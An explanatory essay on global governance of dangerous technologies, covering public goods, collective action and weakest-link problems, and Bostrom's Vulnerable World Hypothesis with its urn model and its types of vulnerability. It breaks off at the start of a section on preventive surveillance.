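# Global governance of emerging technologies and the semi-anarchic default condition

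## Shared goods, collective action and the absence of a world authority

Global governance is any reliable way for states to solve problems that none of them can solve alone. It can be a treaty, an international agency or even a world government. Interest in applying it to new technologies comes from the worry that an engineered virus or a new kind of weapon could kill people far beyond the country that made it. No existing institution can reliably make every country take precautions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some future invention may devastate civilization unless this changes. He called the present situation the semi-anarchic default condition, because neither police forces nor international institutions can reliably stop a catastrophic act. His argument draws on older ideas from economics and international relations about why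 groups often fail to protect what they share.

### Common-pool resources and public goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Reiss (2021) sets out the four combinations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Public Goods*. The table below adds some international examples.

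| | Each use leaves less for others | Each use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep outsiders out** | Private goods: food, a dose of vaccine | Club goods: a film in a cinema |
| **Hard to keep outsiders out** | Common-pool resources: ocean fish, the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions | Public goods: national defence, freedom from a pandemic |

*The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) describes the atmosphere as a sink, a resource that people overuse by putting too much in rather than taking too much out. It can absorb only so much carbon dioxide before the climate warms by a given amount, so each tonne one country emits takes up room that another might have wanted to use. Freedom from a pandemic is not used up in this way. Once health services end an outbreak, people everywhere are safe from it, and people in Kenya are no less safe because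 people in Peru are safe too.

Safety from a dangerous technology is mostly a public good. If a group of states prevents the release of an engineered virus, states that contributed nothing are just as safe as those that did. But a government can sometimes protect its own people without protecting others, for instance by stockpiling vaccine. Bostrom, like many others, describes the problem of providing this safety in terms of "global commons" and the "tragedy of the commons", but it is only loosely a common-pool problem.

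The looseness matters because the two kinds of good call for different remedies. The natural remedy for a common-pool resource is rationing, which means setting a total, dividing it into shares, and penalizing those who take more than their share. A little cheating does only a little damage. Bostrom himself remarks that polluters can answer for their emissions after the fact, and that it is tolerable if a few escape. Safety from a virus can't be divided into shares. Somebody has to pay for inspections and give up profitable but risky research, and in the worst cases one lapse can undo everyone else's efforts.

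The two problems overlap in the rules that govern a common-pool resource. Dietz and colleagues observe that these rules are themselves a public good, because every user benefits from them, including those who did not help write or enforce them. A fishery with a sensible quota, for example, still needs someone willing to enforce it.

Reiss counts scientific ideas among the public goods because one person's use of an idea doesn't reduce what is left for others, and because ideas are hard to keep from spreading. A recipe for a weapon has the same two properties, so dangerous results are hard to contain for the same reasons that science is useful to share.

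### Why states hold back

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), is the most famous account of how shared resources are ruined. On a pasture open to all, each herdsman keeps nearly all the gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so all of them add animals until the pasture fails. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His argument applies to a pasture with no rules, whose users each choose once without talking to each other, but not to the many villages and fishing communities, documented by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others, that wrote and enforced their own rules.

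Hardin's pasture is an example of a collective action problem. Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, defines this as a situation in which every member of a group does better if all act than if none do, but conflicts of interest threaten to leave them all worse off. A free rider is someone who enjoys a good without sharing the burden of providing it. Cullity distinguishes collective action problems from coordination problems, in which people want the same outcome and only lack information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral but go to different ones. Bostrom uses "coordination problem" more broadly, to include cases where states have strong reasons to cheat.

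Suppose, for example, that each of ten states can pay 4 for a measure, such as strict inspection of its own laboratories, that is worth 1 to every state, including itself. A state that acts alone pays 4 and receives 1, a net loss of 3. If all ten act, each pays 4 and receives 10, a net gain of 6.

| Other states that act | Result for a state that acts | Result for a state that does not |
|---|---|---|
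| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

In every row of the table, a government does better by 3 if it stays out. If all ten governments reason correctly from this table, they will all stay out and get nothing, although each would prefer the 6 it would get if all took part. Each measure costs 4 and produces 10 in total, so the states ought to buy all ten by the usual economic test, which is whether a good is worth more to all its users together than it costs.

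The middle row shows that states can benefit from cooperating even if only some of them take part. Five states that act together each gain 1, which may be enough to start a coalition. But the five outsiders each gain 5 for doing nothing, and any member would be 3 better off if it left.

Either of two changes to the example removes the trap. The first, from Hardin, is a penalty. If somebody can fine a state more than 3 for staying out, contributing becomes the better choice whatever the others do. The second is repetition. Suppose the ten states face the same choice every year, and all of them stop contributing for good as soon as one stays out. That state then gains 3 in the first year and loses 6 in every later one. Contributing is therefore the better choice for any state that values each year's benefit at more than a third of the previous year's, which is not a demanding condition. This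 agrees with the experiments that Dietz and colleagues summarize, in which Hardin's prediction holds when people play once without communicating, but not necessarily when they can talk or expect to play again.

It is less clear how far that second escape is available for dangerous technologies. It works only if the others notice the cheating before the disaster. A secret weapons programme may go unnoticed, and a technology that can do irreparable harm on its first misuse may leave no later chance to punish anyone.

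The example also simplifies the problem by assuming that everybody knows what the measure is worth to each state. Reiss points out that people have a motive to understate how much they value a public good, in the hope that others will pay, and a government in a negotiation has the same motive. It is also not obvious that a state is the right unit. Cullity notes that climate change is a free-rider problem among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their joint failure, but apparently not among individuals, because today's old and rich can pass the burden to later generations without being worse off. A minister who expects to leave office in four years may have incentives closer to the individual's than to the nation's.

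### Goods that depend on the weakest member

So far, the level of a shared good has been the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under his weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. A sea wall that many landowners build in sections protects them only up to the height of its lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several countries look for a vaccine formula and one success is enough for all.

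Preventing the misuse of a very dangerous technology can be a global weakest-link problem. For example, a pathogen could be so contagious that a single release anywhere would start a worldwide epidemic. If each of 190 states had a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a release on its own territory over some period, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.999^190, or about 83 percent. There would be roughly a one-in-six chance of catastrophe even if every government were doing an excellent job. If each state were 99 percent reliable, the chance that all would succeed would fall to about 15 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent, each state would need to be about 99.995 percent reliable.

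(Strictly, this is worse than Hirshleifer's rule. If only the minimum counted, 190 states at 99.9 percent would give a world at 99.9 percent. Here the small chances of failure accumulate.)

Improving safeguards in the weakest state can help more than perfecting them everywhere else. If one state has only a 50 percent chance of preventing a release and each of the other 189 has a 99.9 percent chance, the chance that all 190 succeed is about 41 percent. Making the 189 perfect would raise it only to 50 percent, whereas bringing the weakest state up to their standard would raise it to about 83 percent. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safeguards in countries that cannot afford them, and an agreement that leaves out a few uncooperative governments may be worth much less than its long list of members suggests.

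States have less to gain from free-riding on weakest-link goods, because a state that shirks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be lowest for these goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed it. If the measures in the ten-state example were instead worth 10 to each state when all ten acted and nothing otherwise, a state that expected the other nine to act would gain 6 by joining them, after paying its 4, and nothing by staying out. It would have no reason to cheat, but it might still hold back for fear that another state would fail to act and its money would be wasted. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Credible inspection can do a good deal to solve it, even without heavy penalties.

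That reassurance holds only if every state wants the shared good and can contribute to it. A government that has lost control of part of its territory cannot guard the laboratories there, even if it wants to. Another may value its citizens' privacy more than the close monitoring its neighbours demand. Neither is free-riding in the ordinary sense, and a better-designed agreement among willing states would not get either to contribute.

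### Anarchy, global governance and world government

Within a country, the standard remedy for free-riding is a tax. Reiss quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody would build a lighthouse for private gain without a compulsory levy, because nobody can make passing ships pay a toll. No world authority can tax states to maintain their shared safety or compel them to change their laws.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy", from the Greek for "without a ruler", to mean that no authority stands above states to settle their disputes and enforce the result. The term does not imply disorder, since under anarchy airlines still fly across borders, states keep most of their trade agreements, and most pairs of countries are at peace at any given time. The main schools of thought largely accept this description but disagree about what follows from it. Realists expect states to rely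 on themselves and to treat a neighbour's gain in security as their own loss. Liberals think trade and international institutions can greatly reduce this self-reliance and rivalry. Constructivists hold that the consequences of anarchy depend on whether states regard one another as friends or enemies.

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that individuals need a sovereign to keep the peace between them, but he did not extend the argument to states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Hobbes thought the rivalry of states less miserable for ordinary people than life with no state at all, and he considered leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last". The possibility that a league will not last matters more for a weapon that could destroy civilization than it did for the wars Hobbes knew.

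The same encyclopedia entry defines world government as the idea of all humankind under one common political authority, which is only one possible form of global governance. In 1795 Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction between a federation of free states, which would secure peace without acquiring the powers of a state, and an international state that would have those powers. Bostrom asks for global governance strong enough to hold even when vital national interests conflict with it, and he allows that either a single dominant country or powerful multilateral institutions might provide it. Showing that the world needs this capacity is therefore not enough to justify a world government, and objections to world government may not apply to other ways of providing the capacity.

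Bostrom's phrase "semi-anarchic" broadens the international relations term "anarchy", which refers to the lack of an authority above states. He treats anarchy as a matter of degree and also includes states' limited control over individuals within their borders. Bostrom, a philosopher, released *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as a working paper in 2018, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in November 2019. He was then a professor at the University of Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks and the long-term future until it closed in 2024.

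## The semi-anarchic default condition and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been grey, meaning mildly harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he credits to luck rather than careful policy. A black ball couldn't be put back once drawn, because people can't un-invent a technology.

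The worry is much older than the image. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could survive or was bound to destroy itself. LessWrong's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* says the speech was arguably an early expression of the idea.

The urn is a crude model, as Bostrom admits. Researchers often have some idea of what they will find, one discovery leads to others, and many people draw from the urn at once. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that the model makes technology look more random than it is. He thinks researchers could map possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. His proposal is a way of coping with a black ball and gives no reason to doubt that the urn contains one.

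### Easy nukes

The most obvious black ball would be a cheap and simple weapon of mass destruction. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

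In that world Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. If he had explained the danger to other physicists, he would have spread the knowledge, and if he had kept quiet, they would have continued their research and made the discovery themselves. A government ban on nuclear physics would have set people guessing about its purpose, and some of them would have guessed correctly. Voters might have agreed to the confiscation of glass and batteries after explosions destroyed a few cities, but nobody could have collected every piece. In the more optimistic version, people abandon many places, give up glass and electricity, and live under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

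It was lucky, then, that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) points out that energy accounts for little of their cost. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the US armed forces and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Since a well-informed person in 1945 could still find the real bomb absurd, the fact that an easier one seems absurd is weak evidence that it is impossible.

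### The hypothesis and the three features of the condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group on their territory to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
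2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems and protect global commons, particularly when the stakes are high and vital national security interests are at issue.
3. Motives are diverse. There are a great many actors, both individuals and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest, for the sake of money, power, status or comfort. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and these few are the "apocalyptic residual".

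In a note to the definition, Bostrom points out that anarchy exists among individuals as well as among states, since even highly functional states fail to prevent every murder. A country of 50 million people with one murder per 100,000 inhabitants a year would count as very safe, yet it would have 500 murders a year. People can tolerate this failure rate because most murderers kill one person, but they could not if each murderer were able to destroy a city. Whether a state's policing is good enough therefore depends on what its citizens have the means to do, and a new weapon can make a state dangerously weak even if the state itself has not changed.

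The anarchy is a matter of degree at both levels, which is why the hypothesis includes the word "sufficiently". The world might do enough to contain one dangerous technology but remain exposed to another. Nielsen remarks that the first two features mostly describe what the world lacks. The definition therefore leaves the alternative open, so the world could exit the condition through very different political arrangements.

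Ćirković objects instead that all three features become relevant only after a dangerous technology has appeared. He considers the process of invention itself anarchic, and would count better control over the direction of research as a partial exit from the condition.

### How bad, and how likely

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Losing 15 percent of the population today would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, which as a share of population is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

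Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold for devastation at human extinction. He chose a lower threshold because he wanted to know when the dangers of the present world order would outweigh reasonable objections to changing it drastically, and something well short of extinction seems enough to outweigh them. People who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and people who value their country's sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

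The lower bar makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also weakens the case for accepting a remedy with permanent drawbacks. A world that has lost a sixth of its people can still learn from the disaster and reform itself, which would be impossible after extinction.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, "to be at all confident" that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving the question open, since a question can be valuable before anyone knows the answer. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which it is extremely unlikely that any attainable capabilities would make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition.

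One argument for a friendly world is that if some simple arrangement of matter could set off a catastrophe, it would probably have arisen by chance already, over billions of years. Nielsen replies that chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, whereas someone who understands the science can deliberately make the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would have little experience of fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so the first chemist to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight.

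Humanity's own record is somewhat better evidence. Most people would survive a disaster at the 15 percent threshold and remember it, so the absence of any such memory shows that past inventions were not black balls. It shows much less about inventions that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. The danger can also change without any new discovery in physics. Nielsen's example is a pathogen, which may or may not cause a pandemic depending on people's existing immunity. None of this makes the hypothesis probable, but it supports the view that nobody can rule it out.

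### Four ways for a technology to devastate civilization

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what would cause the damage. He added the accidental kind last but called it Type-0.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people who have the means | Rare motives, such as hatred or delusion |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | One or a few powerful actors, usually states | Strong incentives, such as fear of attack |
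| Type-2b | Worse global warming | A great many people, each doing slight harm | Ordinary incentives, such as money and convenience |
| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | People using a technology in good faith | They do not know about a hidden risk |

### Type-1: easy nukes

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single use does, the harder the technology can be to use and still create this vulnerability. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after one release, civilization would probably last only a few years. A bomb that anyone could make in an afternoon would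 also devastate civilization, even if each one destroyed only a single city, because hundreds of people would use one independently.

He expects this because people vary so much. For almost any reckless or self-defeating act, some small fraction of humanity would choose it, whether from ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion, a failed extortion plan, or curiosity about what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, though that figure is a guess. He notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Their efforts show that some groups want to kill on a very large scale, but they don't show how many people would want to end civilization.

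Suppose that 10,000 people can each end civilization, and that each has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of trying and succeeding. If they act independently, the chance that none succeeds in a given year is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves a yearly risk of about 9.5 percent. Civilization's median survival time is then about seven years, and its chance of lasting 30 years is only about 5 percent.

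*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives the general formula. If *E* people have the means and each has a yearly chance *P* of using them, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. Only the product of *E* and *P* matters much. Ten people who each have a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would be about as dangerous as the 10,000 in the example. Halving the number of people with the means would only double the median, from seven years to fourteen.

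Realistic values for the two numbers are very hard to find. Sotos counted about 180,000 names that appeared on at least five scientific publications about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and used this as a rough estimate of how many people might be able to exploit a dangerous technique. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median survival time of 3.8 years for an assumed yearly chance of one in a million per person. If an attacker also needs a lot of money and staff, so that only 2,755 organizations or people qualify, the same assumed chance gives 251 years. The formula shows how quickly tiny chances add up, but it cannot yet be used to predict how long civilization will last. Whether destructive capability is spreading is a separate empirical question.

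The formula also treats *P* as constant and each person's choice as independent, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Bostrom expects the first attack with an easy nuclear bomb to inspire others to try the same, which would raise the risk. A shocked public might also accept strict controls after one city was destroyed, which would lower it. With a pathogen that ends civilization on its first release, there would be no such warning.

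Ćirković adds that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes, and he thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies help to create it. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He is surely right that political conditions can change how many people would want to destroy civilization, though a novel is poor evidence of how large the effect is.

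### Type-2a: safe first strike

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. The Cold War came close to this. The two superpowers had enough nuclear warheads to do it, but by the mid-1960s each also had weapons that would survive an attack, notably missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and warheads so fragile that one explosion destroyed others over a wide area. The side that struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed.

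Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, describe how this could lead to a war that nobody wanted. Each side might attack only because it feared that the other's fear would drive it to attack. They add that if the weapons were also easy to hide, the two sides could not escape by agreeing to disarm, because neither could check that the other had done so.

The numbers below are again only an illustration. They give the result for one of two rival states.

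| | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This state waits** | 0 | −100 |
| **This state strikes** | −10 | −60 |

Neither state gains by attacking a peaceful rival, since it would lose 10 by striking and nothing by waiting. If the chance that the rival will strike is *p*, a state's expected payoff is −100*p* from waiting and −10(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −10 − 50*p*, from striking. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2, so a state does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 percent.

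That threshold is dangerous because each state's estimate depends on the other's. A government that sees only a 10 percent chance of attack has no reason to strike. But if it suspects that its rival puts the chance of attack above 20 percent, it should expect the rival to strike and therefore strike first. Both states then get −60, although both could have had 0.

Secure submarines remove the trap. Suppose they raise a state's loss from striking a waiting rival from 10 to 90, because of retaliation, and each side's loss from a mutual attack from 60 to 100. Striking is then never better than waiting, however much a government fears attack. If a first strike on a waiting rival instead brought an economic profit of 5, striking would be the better choice whatever the other state did, and reassurance would not help. Bostrom considers this possibility too, for example if a new technology made land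 or raw materials much more valuable to a conqueror. The 2a category includes both wars of fear, which have the structure of an assurance game, and wars of profit, which are closer to the ten-state example in which each state does best by staying out.

Scholars disagree about how close the real Cold War came to disaster. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on recorded near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the risk was always very low.

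### Type-2b: worse global warming

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization, so no single actor has to be powerful. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, where emissions that would have caused about 3°C of warming cause 15 or 20°C instead. He also supposes that fossil fuels are more plentiful, that clean energy is harder to develop, and perhaps that the warming stays hidden until it comes all at once.

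He concedes that human civilization probably could not have arisen on such a planet, since natural carbon dioxide levels were much higher in the distant past. A less remote possibility involves chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They are also powerful greenhouse gases, and they could have proved useful on a far larger scale.

Suppose an action would devastate civilization if half the world's population took it, but saves money for each person who takes it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent of a year's income might be enough to tempt half of humanity. He points to how little most people give to global charity, though he allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good. This is Hardin's tragedy of the commons on a planetary scale. The harm comes from many people acting on ordinary motives, and there would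 be no problem if only a few people drove cars or cut down trees.

### Type-0: surprising strangelets

A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk in a technology that, by default, causes accidental devastation when the technology is discovered. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed the possibility put its chance at practically zero. The greater worry is that their analysis contains a mistake. If a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one such calculation in a thousand is seriously flawed, the chance of a flaw matters far more than the calculated figure.

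One such mistake occurred in March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15. The new fuel contained two forms of lithium, and Bostrom explains that the scientists had assumed only one would contribute to the reaction. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to the fuel, although the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) states that exactly how the error happened was still classified. The fallout made people on nearby islands gravely ill and contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat.

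The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had faced a far more important question, which Edward Teller raised in 1942: could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere or the oceans? Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered a study, which indicated that it would not, and the Trinity test of July 1945 confirmed this. Bostrom uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for an imagined world in which the atmosphere could ignite and the physicists overlooked this as easily as their successors overlooked the lithium.

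Bostrom thinks the possibility that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere fits Type-0 only ambiguously, though it looks like a perfect example. Suppose scientists had estimated a 1 percent chance of ignition and could have settled the question with another ten years of work. Humanity would presumably have preferred to wait, but the project's leaders might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The disaster would then have resulted from rivalry as well as bad luck. That would make it a Type-2a case, in which the harm takes the form of a risk externality, a danger that falls partly on people other than the actor who creates it. Bostrom sees the same structure in a possible race to build superintelligent AI, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He therefore reserves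 Type-0 for cases in which the main actors would have gone ahead even if well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The real tests are hard to classify by that standard. Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, so fear of a German bomb helps explain the project but not the final decision to test. Castle Bravo was part of the arms race with the Soviet Union. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that when India's prime minister called for a halt to testing after the accident, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that Moscow could cancel out the American lead by breaking a moratorium. Rivalry made it harder to stop testing even after the scientists learned that their calculations could be badly wrong.

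### Which of these are problems of shared goods

Types 2a and 2b are collective action problems because the danger would disappear if everyone able to cause it could make a binding agreement. In the "safe first strike" scenario, both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual destruction. In the "worse global warming" scenario, each person would gain more from everyone's restraint than from their own emissions. The shared good is peace in the first case and a livable climate in the second.

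An agreement would not help in a pure Type-0 case, because the parties would not know of the danger and would agree to go ahead. Bostrom points out that even the strangelet example is not entirely pure, because nations compete for scientific prestige, and the people who allocate research funding may care more about satisfying intellectual curiosity than the public that provides the money does.

An agreement would not help directly with Type-1 either, since somebody who wants to destroy civilization has no reason to sign or keep one. Nearly everyone else already agrees that mass murder should be illegal, and the difficulty is enforcement. Each state enforces its own laws, but if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, each state's safety depends on the policing of all the others. Type-1 then also becomes a problem among states, and a severe form of the weakest-link problem that Hirshleifer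 described. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to take the necessary precautions, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

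## Bostrom's argument that safety requires global governance

A vulnerable world would not necessarily be doomed. It could survive a black ball if people changed the world order enough to keep the danger from becoming a catastrophe, which Bostrom calls stabilization. He argues by elimination that doing this reliably would take two new capacities, and that one of them is strong global governance:

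1. Suppose the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If technology keeps developing in the semi-anarchic default condition, civilizational devastation will at some point become extremely likely.
2. There are four ways to prevent this: restrict technology, change people's motives, police preventively, or govern globally.
3. A general halt to technology is unrealistic and would be a disaster in itself, and slowing down selected technologies gives only partial protection.
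4. Nobody is likely to change people's motives enough.
5. Secrecy, access limits, deterrence and caution each fail against some kinds of black ball.
6. Preventive policing can stop individuals, but it cannot restrain states or make an unwilling state police its own people.
7. A general ability to survive black balls therefore requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.
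8. Both take years to build, and a black ball may give far less warning, so the world may need to have them in advance.

Each of the four ways in step 2 removes one of the conditions under which the hypothesis predicts devastation, so the list is logically complete. Some measures are classified oddly, however, such as better air filters, which count as restricting technology because Bostrom treats promoting protective inventions and slowing dangerous ones as two parts of the same approach.

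Step 7 is about a general ability. If people knew they faced only one danger, such as a particular kind of pathogen, a much narrower ability might be enough.

### Restricting technology

Bostrom counts scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and even ideologies as technology, so stopping technological development completely would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He calls this "hardly realistic". He also thinks permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could.

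That second reason depends on his values. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that by Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe, and they doubt that many people would agree. Someone who rejects the definition still has to address feasibility.

Bostrom favours giving up some particularly dangerous lines of research. One is laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs in a small plant. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly justify that risk. More broadly, he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, since it is much better to have a vaccine before the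 virus. But if the means of destruction have a permanent advantage over the means of defence, as may be the case with nuclear weapons, this approach can only delay the danger.

Cremer and Kemp question whether fine-tuning the speed of many interlinked technologies would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They also doubt that anyone can tell, years in advance, which inventions will be dangerous. As evidence that bans can work, they cite the 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. The convention followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and it seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons.

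This is a fair objection to step 3, but it weakens the conclusion less. A ban protects everyone only if every capable country observes it, including those that would gain a great deal by cheating. An arrangement that reliably achieved this would already be global governance in Bostrom's sense. The convention shows that states can sometimes give up a weapon without any world authority, but it is a fairly easy case because it was never clear how useful weather weapons would be.

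### Changing motives

Better motives would help more when fewer people have to change. In a Type-2a case such as "safe first strike", the actors may be two superpowers or a handful of states. Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a Type-2b case, billions of people have to resist a private gain. If greater altruism doubled the saving that most people would forgo, from 1 to 2 percent of a year's income, it would prevent disaster only where the harmful choice saved them between 1 and 2 percent.

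Type-1 is the hardest case, because a few remaining attackers may be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers it would take. He does not give the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed as follows.

Suppose that 1,000 people would use a new weapon if they had it, and that devastation takes somewhere between 1 and 1,000 attackers. Halving the group to 500 prevents the disaster only if the number required is between 501 and 1,000. Now spread the probability evenly on a log scale, so that the number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. A halving covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of one such tenfold step. If there are *k* steps, the reduction in risk is

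0.30 / *k*

which is 10 percent for *k* = 3 and 5 percent for *k* = 6. For the 8,000 or so undeterrable people in Bostrom's guess, *k* is about 3.9 and the reduction about 8 percent.

The reconstruction assumes that everyone in the residual acts sooner or later, but halving the residual would reduce the risk much more over short periods. In the earlier example of 10,000 people who could each end civilization, halving their number would reduce the risk in one year from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. Over 30 years it would reduce the risk from 95 to 78 percent, and over a century it would make almost no difference. Persuasion and better mental health care could therefore be very valuable for gaining time, even if Bostrom is right that they are not a permanent solution.

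He thinks this approach could also help if a new technique at first requires expert skills and a particular kind of laboratory, perhaps for several years. Careful screening of the staff during that time could reduce the risk substantially.

### Secrecy, access limits, deterrence and caution

Secrecy fails, as it would have for Szilard, because other researchers can make the discovery themselves. It can also backfire. Bostrom notes that scientists' public argument over whether to publish certain results on avian flu drew more attention to the work than quiet publication would have.

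Limits on access work well when a weapon requires something rare. In a TED interview transcribed by Amara, Bostrom proposed that laboratories order DNA from four or five places in the world instead of owning synthesis machines, so that governments could control those few places if they ever had to. Such limits would not help against a weapon made from materials as common as glass, metal and a battery.

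Deterrence doesn't stop people who don't mind being caught, and the apocalyptic residual by definition includes such people. Caution helps if the people about to make a fatal mistake become more careful, but it achieves little if a less careful laboratory takes the place of a careful one, and nothing against someone who wants to cause harm.

### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom thinks a state could guard against Type-1 vulnerabilities only by watching its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. He describes an extreme version of this surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

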